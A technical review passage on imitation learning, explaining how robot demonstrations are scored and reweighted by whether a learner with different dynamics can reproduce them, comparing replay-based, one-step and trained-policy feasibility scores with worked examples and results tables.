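# Scoring and reweighting demonstrations by whether a learner with different dynamics can reproduce them

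## What makes a demonstration infeasible for a learner

Imitation learning trains an agent, usually a robot, on recorded behaviour instead of a hand-written reward. The recordings are called demonstrations, the agent that produced them is the demonstrator, and the agent in training is the learner. Standard methods assume that the demonstrator and learner move in the same way, but often they do not. For example, people demonstrate tasks for robots, and a laboratory may want to train a new arm on data from an old one. In such cases, some of the demonstrations contain motions that the learner's body cannot make. One approach is to estimate how closely the learner could reproduce each demonstration and weight it accordingly in training.

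*Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a bookshelf. An arm with seven joints demonstrates how to place a book in the empty part of a shelf without hitting the books already there. Some demonstrations lift the book over the stack, and others carry it around. The learner is an arm with three working joints that moves only within a single plane. It can still do the task by going over the stack, so it can learn from the demonstrations that do so. The demonstrations that go around are harmful to it, because an arm that follows a sideways path as closely as its joints permit may run into the stack. In the physical version of the task, on a Franka Panda arm, 43 of the 48 demonstrations came from the seven-joint arm, so discarding all of those would have left five.

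### States, actions and ways to imitate

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the arm and the book. An action is a command, such as a speed for each motor. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, written as p(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy chooses an action in each state. A reward scores each step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later ones discounted. A transition is a pair of consecutive states, and a state-only demonstration is a recording of states without actions. The two arms at the bookshelf have the same possible states but different actions and dynamics.

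Work on this problem often uses two kinds of model. A forward dynamics model predicts the next state from a state and an action, and an inverse dynamics model predicts the action that leads from one state to the next. These definitions follow *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of imitation from state-only demonstrations.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to imitate, fits a policy that gives the recorded action in each recorded state. It needs no practice in the environment, but one wrong action can bring the learner to a state that no demonstration covers, where its next action is a guess. If the demonstrations lack actions, an inverse dynamics model of the learner can supply them. However, a learned inverse model returns some action even for an infeasible transition, which no action of the learner can produce, and the policy then learns that action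 as though it were right.

Adversarial imitation trains a policy against a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability c that a sample of behaviour came from the demonstrator. The policy receives the reward log c − log(1 − c). With a perfect discriminator, this equals the logarithm of the ratio between how often the demonstrator produces the sample and how often the learner does. State-only versions usually classify transitions because single states leave out too much. Burnwal and colleagues point out that a learner circling anticlockwise visits exactly the same states as a demonstrator circling clockwise. The discriminator is a neural network and tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. A policy may therefore also earn reward for a motion close to one it cannot make, such as pressing towards the books in the bookshelf example.

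Reward learning, or inverse reinforcement learning, infers the demonstrator's reward from the demonstrations and then trains a policy on it by trial and error. This approach is attractive for a learner with a different body because the goal may carry over even when the motions do not. But the inference is ambiguous, because many rewards explain the same behaviour and several policies may fit the same demonstrations. The maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues deals with the second ambiguity by choosing the most random policy that fits the demonstrations.

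### The definition, and why yes or no is too coarse

A transition from s to s′ is feasible for the learner if the learner has some action that produces it. With deterministic dynamics, Cao and colleagues require an action a for which p(s, a, s′) = 1; with random dynamics, p(s, a, s′) > 0 is enough. A demonstration is feasible if every transition in it is. The three-joint arm might be able to perform a late step in the sideways route if someone first placed it at that point, but the demonstration is still infeasible because the arm cannot perform an earlier step needed to get there.

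For random dynamics, requiring each transition to have positive probability is too weak a test. If motor noise could cause any displacement, however improbable, every demonstration would pass. In this case Cao and colleagues therefore measure the expected distance between the state the learner reaches and the state the demonstration shows.

The deterministic condition, by contrast, is too strict. It rejects a demonstration that goes over the books but drifts a centimetre out of the three-joint arm's plane, just as it rejects a route half a metre to the side. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, object to a yes-or-no score because a nearly feasible demonstration is useful for learning and one far from feasible is not. Their method and that of Cao and colleagues both instead measure a deviation, the gap between the demonstration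 and the closest that the learner comes to it, and turn it into a score between 0 and 1.

Measurements on a real arm support this objection. In *FeasibleCap*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) mount a phone on a handheld gripper and check every frame of a human demonstration against a model of the target robot. A frame passes if the robot can reach the pose without exceeding a joint's speed limit or hitting itself. In ten pick-and-place demonstrations recorded without any warning to the demonstrator, an average of 83% of frames failed, and at least 56% failed in every demonstration. A strict filter would have discarded all ten, yet eight completed the task when the arm replayed them. The replay ran under a speed cap, so the arm may not have kept the demonstrated pace, and replay success is a looser standard than reproducing each step. However, it is arguably the standard that matters for training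 a pick-and-place policy.

Small violations of a robot's limits can make a demonstration fail on replay. Yin and colleagues had people toss a block into a bin with warnings switched on. The remaining failures were concentrated at the release, where the flick of the wrist exceeded the robot's joint speeds for one or two frames, too briefly for anyone to react. Four of the ten tosses missed on replay. A couple of bad frames in the middle of a reach would probably have made no difference, so a good score has to account for where in the task a deviation occurs as well as how large it is.

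Yes-or-no filters are still in use. *Spatial-UMI-Dream* (2026) describes one for handheld demonstrations that drops an entire folding episode if even one frame violates the robot's kinematic limits. It also drops any episode in which a velocity, acceleration or jerk exceeds the dataset's 99th percentile. That threshold comes from the recordings, not the robot, so it removes the most abrupt human motions whether or not the robot could have followed them.

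### What the comparison takes for granted

Comparing the learner's transitions with the demonstrator's requires a shared state space. Two arms share one if the state is the gripper's pose, and so do two versions of one simulated body. A wheeled robot does not share one with a legged robot or a person, so the demonstrations must first be translated, which can spoil the data. *HuMI* (Nai, Zheng et al., 2026) collects human motions for a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 130 cm tall. It avoids the usual practice of scaling the human body down to the robot's size, because a scaled arm no longer reaches the object the human hand was holding. Instead, it keeps the recorded hand and foot positions and solves for the robot's joint angles. Even a shared state space may leave out details that matter, such as how an arm's joints are arranged. A seven-joint arm can hold its gripper in one pose with many joint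 arrangements, and the next step may be possible from only some of them.

Methods that score a demonstration by letting the learner try to follow it also assume shared starting states, since they place the learner at the first recorded state. That is impossible if the learner can't reach that state. Yin and colleagues record each pose relative to the first one and replay the path from the robot gripper's current pose, which works as long as the objects are in the right place relative to the gripper.

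The reward is usually assumed to depend only on the transition, so the same path earns the same return whichever agent takes it. Cao and colleagues consider this assumption normally satisfied because both agents do the same task in the same setting. It fails when the reward depends on effort. For example, a reward that penalizes motor torque gives a strong arm and a weak one different returns for the same lift.

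Finally, these methods discard the demonstrator's actions, since commands for seven motors can't be used directly on an arm with three. Handheld recording captures no robot commands at all. The learner must therefore work out its own actions, and information such as how hard the gripper pressed is lost unless the state includes it. Discarding the actions seems excessive when both robots are the same make, because their dynamics may differ only through a worn part, a low battery or a heavier load. The old commands would then be a fair first guess.

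### Infeasible, poor and difficult

A demonstration can be unsuitable for a learner for different reasons, which call for different treatment. The seven-joint arm's route around the books is infeasible for the three-joint arm, but it would be a good demonstration for a seven-joint learner.

Poor demonstrations do the task badly, whether or not the learner can reproduce them. Cao and Sadigh deliberately produced some by stopping a policy's training after ten epochs and recording it on the learner's own body, so every step was feasible but much of the run was poor. A difference in bodies can also make a demonstration poor. In their driving example, one car can turn freely and another can turn only at right angles. The first car can follow the second car's best route, but it has a faster one. A demonstration that is optimal for its demonstrator can therefore be a poor model for the learner.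 Cao and colleagues leave this case unsolved. The older technique of confidence weighting, which estimates the probability that each step came from an expert, addresses quality but assumes the demonstrations are feasible.

A difficult demonstration is one that the learner can reproduce, but only with a good controller or a lot of training. Nai and colleagues had their humanoid drop onto one knee, pick a ring toy off the floor and lift it, which requires balance over a narrow base and accurate hand placement. Operators who tried to demonstrate the task by teleoperating the robot with an existing system, TWIST2, got no usable recording in a 15-minute session because its controller lost balance during the kneel. With a controller trained on human demonstrations of the task, the robot succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts. Anyone who had measured feasibility with the first controller would have judged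 the kneel impossible. A learner's deviation from a demonstration always reflects both the limits of its body and the shortcomings of its controller, which is the main reason that deleting low-scoring demonstrations risks removing difficult ones.

### Where infeasibility comes from

The number of infeasible demonstrations depends largely on how people record them. In teleoperation the robot itself performs the motion, so the recorded demonstrations are feasible. A handheld gripper records without a robot, and the demonstrator cannot feel the robot's limits. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024), which introduced a widely copied gripper of this kind, relies on filtering afterwards and lists learning from valid but infeasible actions as future work. Yin and colleagues cite replay success rates for ARMADA, a system that shows demonstrators a virtual robot through a headset, of 71.1% with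 the display and 1.3% without it.

Many demonstrations are infeasible because the learner can't reach far enough, would exceed its joint limits or would collide with itself. Nai and colleagues recorded 20 kneeling demonstrations without showing people a preview of the robot in their place, and 14 contained infeasible frames, typically because an adult's hand worked so close to the body that the small robot would have collided with itself. A policy trained on demonstrations recorded without this preview succeeded in one attempt out of ten. Speed is the other common cause. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026), people who were asked to trace a circle with a handheld tool often exceeded the robot's speed limit at their natural pace.

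Geometry and speed limits are easy to check from a model of the robot. Force, friction and balance are harder to check because they depend on the physics of the whole motion. Cao and colleagues isolate some of these causes in simulation. They reduce the joint force in a running robot's front leg to one per cent of normal, and they give one walking demonstrator more than forty times the foot friction of another. For humanoids, *PHUMA* (2025) tests balance by measuring how far the pelvis and lower spine are from the base of support, and its thresholds also exclude sitting. *Movens-Zero* (2026) first fits human motion to the robot's joint and speed limits, then replays every candidate in simulation with a tracking policy, because meeting the limits does not guarantee that the robot can execute the motion.

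Some demonstrations are infeasible for any agent, whatever its body. *LIMMT* (2026) filters out motion-capture recordings in which figures hang in the air or sink into the floor, which even the person recorded could not do.

The first step is to measure the deviation, either with a learned model of the learner's dynamics or, as Cao and colleagues do, with a policy trained to follow each demonstration. Judging quality comes second, because an infeasible demonstration with a high return would set a standard that the learner cannot meet. Cao and Sadigh therefore compare each return only with the returns of nearby demonstrations that have some feasibility. The feasibility and quality scores then become weights, or a filter if the only weights are 0 and 1, and the learner trains on the weighted data. The last step, which is easy to skip, is to compare the resulting policy, on the learner's own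 body, with one trained on the same data without weights. Yin and colleagues replayed their demonstrations on a robot but trained no policy on them, so their results show better recordings and leave open how much better a policy would be.

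## Scoring with a learned model of the learner's dynamics

The most direct test of a transition would be to try the learner's actions one by one until one produced it, but Cao and Sadigh reject this as impractical. The transition probabilities p(s, a, s′) are usually unknown for a real robot. A simulator can try any action, but searching every combination of motor commands at every step of every demonstration would be slow. An inverse dynamics model reduces the search to one candidate action, whose result must then be found. Cao and Sadigh run the action on the learner in simulation, while Takahashi and colleagues predict its result with a learned forward model.

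### Replaying a demonstration

Cao and Sadigh first record the learner's states and actions as it moves at random in a simulator. Every transition in these data is feasible because the learner made it. They then train a neural network f to predict the action between two consecutive states, using the recorded actions as targets.

To score a demonstration s₀, s₁, …, s_N, they place the learner at s₀ and repeat two operations until the demonstration ends:

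a′ₜ = f(s′ₜ₋₁, sₜ)

s′ₜ ~ p(s′ₜ₋₁, a′ₜ, ·)

Here s′ₜ is the state the learner reaches at step t, with s′₀ = s₀. At each step the learner aims for the next demonstrated state from wherever it is, so it can catch up after falling behind. The states it reaches form a second path, which the learner is able to follow. The deviation is the average distance between this path and the demonstration, (1/N) Σ ‖sₜ − s′ₜ‖. Cao and Sadigh convert the deviation into a score that falls from 1 to 0 between two bounds, and they give that score to every transition in the demonstration.

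Cao and Sadigh want the inverse model to return the closest available action for an infeasible transition, so that the learner gets as near as it can. A perfect inverse model would instead return "None", which would bring back the yes-or-no test. However, their training procedure does not guarantee the closest action, because the training data contain only feasible transitions and do not determine what the network returns for infeasible ones. The method relies on the network giving similar actions for similar transitions, which is reasonable for a path slightly beyond the learner's reach but doubtful for one far beyond it.

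### Checking one step at a time

Takahashi and colleagues' method, feasibility-aware behaviour cloning from observation (FABCO), works on the pose of a gripper (three position coordinates and three angles). For each pair of consecutive poses in a demonstration, the inverse model returns an action, and the forward model predicts the pose that this action would produce from the first pose. The deviation is the difference between the predicted pose and the second demonstrated pose. Each check starts from the demonstrated pose rather than the previous prediction.

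They compute the gap separately for each of the six coordinates, turn each gap into a score between 0 and 1, and average the six. This averaging is lenient because a step that misses in only one coordinate still scores at least 5/6, or about 0.83, however large the miss.

The robot generates the training data without a demonstrator. For the earlier version of the system, described in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface*, Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2025) used a UR5e, a six-joint industrial arm. They joined five random points in a 300 by 500 by 450 mm workspace into a path of 50 poses, then recorded poses and velocity commands while a tracking controller drove the arm along it. The arm followed 2,500 such paths in about 2.5 hours, producing 125,000 data points. They trained on 2,000 paths and used the other 500 to choose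 the best version of each model.

The inverse model takes three poses, including the previous one, so its input contains some information about how fast the arm is moving. The forward model takes only the current pose and the command. In the 2026 version, the random paths are smooth curves, a separate network predicts each of the six coordinates, and the data come from the task's workspace. Takahashi and colleagues call the robot time needed to collect the data a key practical difficulty. They suggest building the arm's known geometry into the models, or training them first in simulation and correcting them with a little real data.

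Once the models exist, the one-step check needs neither a robot nor a simulator. It is also fast enough to run during a demonstration, and FABCO uses it to vibrate the handle when a motion scores badly. The replay method has to run the learner itself, usually in a simulator, which Cao and Sadigh list as a limitation. Behaviour cloning on state-only demonstrations already requires an inverse model to supply the missing actions, so the one-step check adds only a forward model.

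### How the gap grows

Suppose a learner can move at most 25 mm per step, and a demonstration moves 40 mm in one step. The learner's best action is to move at full speed in the same direction, which leaves it 15 mm short. With accurate models, both methods give a gap of 15 mm for this step, but they differ on the steps that follow. The table shows this for a demonstration that makes four steps of 40 mm and then four of 10 mm, all in a straight line.

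| Step | Demonstrated position (mm) | Learner's position in replay (mm) | Replay gap (mm) | One-step gap (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| 3 | 120 | 75 | 45 | 15 |
| 4 | 160 | 100 | 60 | 15 |
| 5 | 170 | 125 | 45 | 0 |
| 6 | 180 | 150 | 30 | 0 |
| 7 | 190 | 175 | 15 | 0 |
| 8 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 30 | 7.5 |

The replay gap grows while the demonstration is too fast for the learner, because the shortfalls add up. After twenty steps of 40 mm it would be 300 mm, while the one-step gap would still be 15 mm. The replay gap shrinks only if the learner can move faster than the demonstration. If the last four steps had been 25 mm each instead of 10 mm, the learner would have stayed 60 mm behind, even though it could have made every one of those steps.

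Replay therefore measures whether the learner can keep up with the whole demonstration, but it is poor at showing which step is at fault. In the table, the gap at step 5 is 45 mm even though that step is easy. Cao and colleagues make the same point about following a demonstration with a trained policy. A learner that has already diverged at one step will diverge more at the next, so the distance at a given step is an unfair measure of that step. This is a good reason to give the whole demonstration one score.

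The one-step check finds exactly the four bad steps, which suits a method that weights each step separately. However, it restarts the learner from the demonstrated path at every step, even in places the learner could never reach. At the bookshelf, it would pass any late step of the sideways route that the three-joint arm could make if placed there, even though the arm could not get there itself. Takahashi and colleagues partly address this by dropping an entire demonstration when it has enough low-scoring steps in a row, but a single impossible step would not trigger that rule.

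### How the models go wrong

The table assumed accurate models. Real ones fail in several ways, and some of the failures make an infeasible demonstration look feasible.

The most serious problem is that infeasible transitions lie outside the training data by definition. A learner that moves at most 25 mm per step has never produced a 40 mm step, so an inverse model trained on its movements has to extrapolate. It may return a command 1.6 times the maximum the motors accept. This does little harm in replay, because the simulator caps the command and the learner still falls 15 mm short. In the one-step check, however, the forward model has to extrapolate too. If it has learned that displacement is proportional to the command, it will predict a 40 mm movement, so the two models' errors will cancel and the infeasible step will receive a perfect score.

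The 2025 version of FABCO may avoid this because its networks end in a sigmoid, whose values always lie between 0 and 1. If the outputs are scaled to the range of the training data, as is common, the inverse model cannot return a faster command than the robot has used, and the forward model cannot predict a pose outside the workspace. Part of the same effect could be achieved deliberately by limiting the action to the robot's known maximum before passing it to the forward model.

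Random movement also covers some behaviours badly. It can cover a tabletop workspace fairly evenly, but a four-legged robot moving at random seldom runs, so a demonstration of running may lie outside the data even when the learner could reproduce it. To save computing time, Cao and Sadigh suggest first training a rough policy on all the demonstrations and using it to collect the learner's data, since its movements will be closer to the ones that matter. This would also partly fix the coverage problem.

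In replay, accumulated model error also looks the same as infeasibility. Once the learner has drifted, the inverse model receives the learner's actual state and a demonstrated state that may be too far away to reach in one step, even if the original transition was easy. The model's next output is then less reliable, and the drift can grow. A slow arm can usually correct its position, but a running robot may fall over, which makes the rest of the demonstration look impossible.

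To account for model error, Cao and Sadigh replay the learner's own random trajectories, which they know to be feasible, so any gap must come from the model. The smallest gap is the lower bound, and demonstrations with smaller gaps score 1. For the upper bound, above which demonstrations score 0, they replay the same trajectories with a small disturbance added to the state at each step and take the largest gap. The disturbance sets how much infeasibility they tolerate. They say that without it, the bound might exclude nearly feasible demonstrations, and that using the largest gap among the demonstrations themselves might admit completely infeasible ones. If the disturbance is too large, infeasible demonstrations receive positive scores.

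This calibration is sensible, but its reliability depends on how closely the random trajectories match the demonstrations. If the model makes larger errors on skilled motion than on random motion, a feasible but difficult demonstration can exceed the upper bound and score 0. Takahashi and colleagues set the scale of their score by hand, and in 2025 they listed this as a weakness.

Contact and balance are even harder to model. FABCO's models take only gripper poses and commands, so they can't tell what the gripper is touching. A large command moves the arm normally in free space but produces almost no movement when the arm is pushing a peg into a tight hole. A model trained in free space will therefore pass a demonstration that pushes through resistance the robot could not overcome. Takahashi and colleagues say that tasks with a lot of contact would need a model that accounts for contact.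 The 2026 system also leaves out the opening and closing of the gripper, which a person may do faster than the robot can. Balance depends on momentum, so a legged robot's state has to include velocities. Cao and Sadigh describe all their test environments as free of force interactions, although they argue that their method extends to forces wherever the learner can gather data.

Finally, several actions may produce the same transition. A learner on a circular track can reach the opposite point by going half a turn in either direction. If the training data contain both actions, a network trained by regression predicts something in between, and the average of the two leaves the learner where it is. A feasible transition then shows a large gap. Arms with spare joints have a similar problem, since many joint movements give the same movement of the gripper. FABCO largely avoids it by defining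 the action as the velocity of the gripper and leaving the joints to the robot's own controller, but this makes limits on individual joints harder to detect.

How much a wrong score matters depends on the training method. In behaviour cloning with actions from the inverse model, a low score can mean that the step is infeasible or that the model returned the wrong action for a feasible one. Either way, the action is a bad example to copy and should get less weight. Adversarial imitation from state-only demonstrations doesn't use those actions, so a falsely low score there discards good data.

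### Checking the limits directly

Many robots come with a file that lists their link lengths and joint limits, which can be used to detect some infeasible motions without learning a model. For each frame, Yin and colleagues solve for the joint angles that give the demonstrated pose, check that no joint exceeds its maximum speed, and test for self-collision using simplified shapes with a 2 cm margin. This takes about 0.3 milliseconds per frame on a phone.

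These tests also identify the cause. In the example above, the learner's speed ratio would be 40/25 = 1.6, so the same path would pass if the demonstration were slowed by a factor of 1.6. A 15 mm gap from a learned model, however, might come from speed, reach or a mistake in the model, and Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that their demonstrators have to work out the cause for themselves.

Several systems that show the demonstrator a virtual robot use the same kind of test. In *ARCap* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the virtual arm follows the person's hand but obeys its joint speed limits, so it falls visibly behind when the hand moves too fast. This in effect replays the demonstration with a known model instead of a learned one. *ARCap* also checks for collisions between the virtual robot and a scan of the room, because a robot larger than a human arm hits things that the arm clears.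 A learned model whose only inputs are poses and commands would miss these collisions.

*ARMADA* (2024) adds a warning near singular positions, where an arm can no longer move in some direction. Because several joint arrangements can produce the same gripper pose, *ARMimic* (2025) lets the user step through up to six of them. All of these tests depend on the assumed position of the robot's base, since a pose within reach from one spot may be out of reach from another. *RUMI* (2026), which shows a simulated robot following a handheld gripper, therefore requires the user to align the virtual base accurately with the real workspace.

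Torque is harder to check. For an arm that touches nothing, a motion requires torques τ = M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q), where q holds the joint angles, M describes how the arm's mass is distributed, C accounts for the effects of speed, and g accounts for gravity. The motion is feasible if every torque stays within its limit. But the accelerations q̈ come from differentiating recorded positions twice, which amplifies noise, and the formula needs extra terms for whatever the gripper is holding or pressing. Holding a 2 kg object 0.8 m from a joint takes about 16 newton metres even when the arm is still, and a recording of the hand's pose does not include the object's weight. None of Yin and colleagues' three tests covers torque.

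Even where a file of joint limits exists, a learned model has the advantage of describing how the robot actually behaves, including its controller's lag and any wear. FABCO's own experiments probably did not need this. Low scores came mainly from leaving the workspace in one of the 2026 tasks and from exceeding the speed limit in the other, and simple limits would have caught both. Takahashi and colleagues did not compare their score with such limits. The case for learning is stronger for a robot whose motion depends on friction or water resistance, because a file of joint limits cannot describe what that robot can do.

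### The replay score on its own

Cao and Sadigh tested their feasibility score alone and then multiplied by a second score for quality. In each simulated environment, they used 1,000 demonstrations drawn from an optimal policy on the learner's own body, a half-trained policy on that body, and an optimal policy on a different body. The table gives the return of the final policy, where higher is better. Returns are comparable only within a row.

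| Setting | No weights | Feasibility only | Feasibility and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-link arm, turns clockwise only | −123 ± 6 | −122 ± 5 | −94 ± 10 |
| One-link arm, turns anticlockwise only | −128 ± 9 | −121 ± 8 | −91 ± 4 |
| Slow car | −6218 ± 179 | −7364 ± 455 | −654 ± 103 |
| Fast car | −6232 ± 69 | −7188 ± 845 | −1429 ± 672 |
| Swimmer, back joint locked | 20 ± 7 | 24 ± 5 | 122 ± 13 |
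| Swimmer, front joint locked | 12 ± 3 | 0 ± 6 | 167 ± 6 |
| Four-legged robot, legs near x-axis | −48 ± 8 | −42 ± 10 | 1979 ± 83 |
| Four-legged robot, legs near y-axis | 1152 ± 85 | 1621 ± 94 | 1709 ± 412 |
| Three-joint arm, simulated | −1415 ± 9 | −1412 ± 6 | −979 ± 89 |
| Three-joint arm, real | −1177 ± 1156 | −1203 ± 412 | −500 ± 201 |

Weighting by feasibility alone clearly helped in one of ten settings, the four-legged robot with its legs near the y-axis. It made no clear difference in most of the others and did worse than no weighting for the slow car and for the swimmer with its front joint locked.

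These results are weaker evidence about the score than they seem, because of how the data were mixed. For the swimmer, 1% of the demonstrations were good ones on the learner's own body, 49.5% were poor ones on that body, and 49.5% came from the other body. A perfect feasibility filter that removed all of the last group would leave a set that was 98% poor. The filter would also have removed demonstrations by a skilled agent, which may explain why it sometimes hurt performance. In a separate test on the swimmer, Cao and Sadigh kept the good demonstrations at 1% and replaced infeasible ones with poor ones, and the feasibility-only policy got worse as the share of poor demonstrations rose.

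The better evidence for the score is the effect of adding it to quality weighting. The swimmer with the locked back joint had a return of 63 with quality weighting alone and 122 with both scores, and the real arm's return rose from −902 to −500. On the four-legged robot with legs near the y-axis, the difference was within the spread of the results.

Cao and colleagues later tested the replay score on demonstrations that were all optimal for the bodies that produced them, which is a fairer test of feasibility alone. On a swimmer, it gave an average return of 48, against 31 for adversarial imitation without weights, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference means little. The replay score did worse than no weights on a two-legged walker whose demonstrators had different foot friction (227 against 261) and on a one-legged hopper under different gravity (1,916 against 3,010).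 Two of the researchers had devised the replay method, so a careless implementation is unlikely to explain these poor results. They would be expected if small errors in the inverse model made the replayed robot fall, but the experiments do not isolate that cause.

Cao and colleagues do blame the inverse model in general terms, writing that the replay score depends heavily on its accuracy and that such a model can be hard to learn. They designed their own method to use a policy trained to follow the demonstrations instead.

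## Scoring by training a policy to follow each demonstration

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If the reward measures how closely the learner follows a demonstration, the trained policy shows how closely the learner can follow it, without an inverse dynamics model. Cao and colleagues build their feasibility score this way. Their method needs an environment where the learner can practise, which may be a simulator or the robot itself, but it does not need the transition probabilities or the reward of the real task.

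### The feasibility MDP

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual way to set out a reinforcement-learning problem. It consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward, a set of starting states and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Cao and colleagues keep the learner's states, actions and dynamics, so the policy can do only what the learner's body can do, and replace the rest. They call the result a feasibility MDP. Its reward at each step is minus the distance between the state the learner reaches, s, and the state the demonstration shows, sᵈ:

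R = −‖sₜ₊₁ − sᵈₜ₊₁‖

The reward is zero for a perfect match and negative otherwise.

In the one-step version, the learner starts at a demonstrated state picked at random, takes one action, and receives the reward for the next demonstrated state. This resembles Takahashi and colleagues' one-step check, but uses a trained policy and the learner's real dynamics instead of two learned models. Like that check, it can start the learner in states it may never reach, so Cao and colleagues reject it.

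In the trajectory version, the learner starts at the first state of a demonstration and tries to follow it to the end. At each step, the reward compares the learner's state with the demonstrated state for that step. This version requires only the starting states to be reachable by the learner.

The trajectory version resembles the replay method of Cao and Sadigh, but a trained policy can plan ahead, while an inverse model aims only for the next state. Suppose again that the learner can move at most 25 mm per step. A demonstration moves out at 40 mm per step for four steps, then back at the same speed for four. In replay, the learner is still moving outwards at step five, after the demonstration has turned back, and its average gap from the demonstration is 30 mm. The best possible policy moves out less at step five so that it can return sooner, which reduces the average gap to about 26 mm.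 Planning matters more for legged robots, which have to shift their weight before they lift a foot.

After training, Cao and colleagues run the policy along each demonstration, sum the discounted distances, and convert the total into a weight between 0 and 1 with an exponential function. They give every transition in a demonstration the same weight, partly because of the drift described above. Their other reason is that the kind of adversarial imitation they use learns from full runs, so once one stretch of a demonstration is far from feasible, the rest is of little use.

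Cao and colleagues use the straight-line (L2) distance between state vectors. On a simulated swimmer, the sum of absolute differences worked about as well, but the angle between the two vectors worked worse because it ignores their size. The states of these simulated bodies mix joint angles with speeds, and speeds can dominate the distance because they often have larger numerical values. Dividing each coordinate by its typical range would be a sensible precaution.

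### What a discount of 0.9 leaves out

Cao and colleagues multiply the distance at step t by 0.9ᵗ because the gap tends to keep growing once the learner diverges from a long demonstration. Without this discount, every infeasible demonstration would have a very large total distance, and the score could not separate a nearly feasible demonstration from one that is far from feasible.

With this discount, the first n steps of a long demonstration carry 1 − 0.9ⁿ of the total weight, which is about 99.5% for n = 50. The table gives the shares for three discount factors.

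| Discount factor | First 10 steps | First 50 steps | First 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 65% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 39% | 87% |

Runs in the standard versions of the simulated environments last up to 1,000 steps. With a factor of 0.9, a gap at step 100 gets about 1/34,000 of the weight of the same gap at step 1. A demonstration that becomes infeasible halfway through would therefore score almost the same as one feasible throughout.

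For the two-legged walker, a time step normally lasts 0.008 seconds, so the score depends on the first 0.4 seconds of a walk, which is less than a full stride. The method still had its largest success on this body, so the opening movements must have been enough to tell the demonstrators apart. That is plausible when the bodies' dynamics already differ at the first push of the foot. The opening movements would not be enough for a block toss, because the release comes at the end and is the part most likely to require more speed than the robot can reach.

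The discount also affects the policy. With a factor of 0.9, rewards more than about ten steps ahead matter little, so the policy gains little reward by giving up some closeness now to avoid a fall twenty steps later. Cao and colleagues recommend a higher factor for agents that move only a little per step and a lower one for agents that move a lot. They used 0.9 everywhere and say it worked well, but report no results for other values. Another solution would be to cap the distance at each step and drop the discount. A single fall could then not dominate the total, and the end of the task would count as much as the beginning.

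### Demonstrations that part from the same state

Cao and colleagues train one policy per demonstrator to follow all of that demonstrator's demonstrations. The policy's only input is the learner's current state, so it has no information about which demonstration to follow. If two demonstrations leave the same state in different directions, the policy cannot follow both.

Suppose two demonstrations start from the same point and move 10 mm per step, one to the right and one to the left. A policy that goes right matches the first and is 20 mm, 40 mm and then 60 mm away from the second. A policy that stays put is 10 mm, 20 mm and then 30 mm away from both. The total distance is the same for both policies, so training does not favor either one. If three demonstrations go right and one goes left, the best policy follows the majority, and the one that goes left receives a low score even though the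 learner could easily reproduce it.

This could cause scoring errors at the bookshelf. If most of the seven-joint arm's demonstrations went around the books, the policy would stay at the edge of its plane closest to that route, and the usable demonstrations, which went over the books, would score badly.

The problem probably did little harm in the simulated experiments. Each demonstrator's recordings were optimal for its body, and a single trained policy usually acts the same way in the same state. People are less consistent, so a set of human demonstrations will often show a task done in several ways or at different speeds.

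One solution is to train a separate policy for each demonstration, but this takes a lot of training. Cao and colleagues report that a feasibility policy takes about 500,000 steps of practice in their simulated environments. Training one for each of 1,100 demonstrations would take 550 million steps, roughly eight times as many as the final imitation learning needed. A single policy can instead follow different demonstrations if it receives the next demonstrated state as an input, which requires less training. The tracking policies for humanoid robots described below work this way.

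### The simulated bodies and the mix of demonstrations

Cao and colleagues tested the method on four simulated bodies. For each one, they created four demonstrators and a learner by changing a physical property. In the main settings, only the first two demonstrators resemble the learner.

| Body | What varies | Learner | Demonstrators | Demonstrations from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, three links | Angle limits of front and back joints | 100°, 10° | 100°, 12°; 100°, 20°; 100°, 100°; 10°, 100° | 50, 50, 500, 500 |
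| Walker, two legs | Foot friction | 24.9 | 19.9; 9.9; 0.9; 0.7 | 50, 50, 500, 500 |
| Half-cheetah, front and back legs | Joint force in front and back legs, relative to normal | 0.01, 1 | 0.05, 1; 0.5, 1; 1, 0.5; 1, 0.05 | 25, 25, 500, 500 |
| Hopper, one leg | Gravity | 15.0 | 20.0; 9.81; 5.0; 2.0 | 50, 50, 500, 500 |

The dissimilar demonstrators supply at least ten times as many demonstrations as the similar ones. Cao and colleagues state that they chose the mixes so that directly imitating all the demonstrations could not produce an optimal policy, since otherwise there would be no problem to solve. This is a reasonable test of whether a score can find a few useful demonstrations among many harmful ones, but it gives little evidence of how much the score would help with an ordinary dataset, where harmful demonstrations may be a minority.

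They also ran a second setting for two of the bodies. For the walker, the learner had a foot friction of 0.9. Two demonstrators with friction of 29.9 and 19.9 supplied 500 demonstrations each, and two with 1.1 and 0.7 supplied ten each. For the half-cheetah, the learner's printed joint forces are exactly the same as those of a demonstrator that supplied 500 of the 1,050 demonstrations, and nearly the same as those of one that supplied another 500. This would make the setting easy for plain imitation, which contradicts the stated aim, so the printed forces may contain a mistake.

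### Returns and significance

After scoring, Cao and colleagues trained the final policy with adversarial imitation from state-only demonstrations, sampling transitions with higher scores more often. They ran each experiment five times and averaged each policy's return over 100 attempts. The table shows the mean and standard deviation for the main settings, along with the average return of the demonstrations.

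| Body | No weights | Replay score | Trained-policy score | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.9 ± 23.5 | 48.2 ± 39.0 | 74.3 ± 20.1 | 106 ± 3 |
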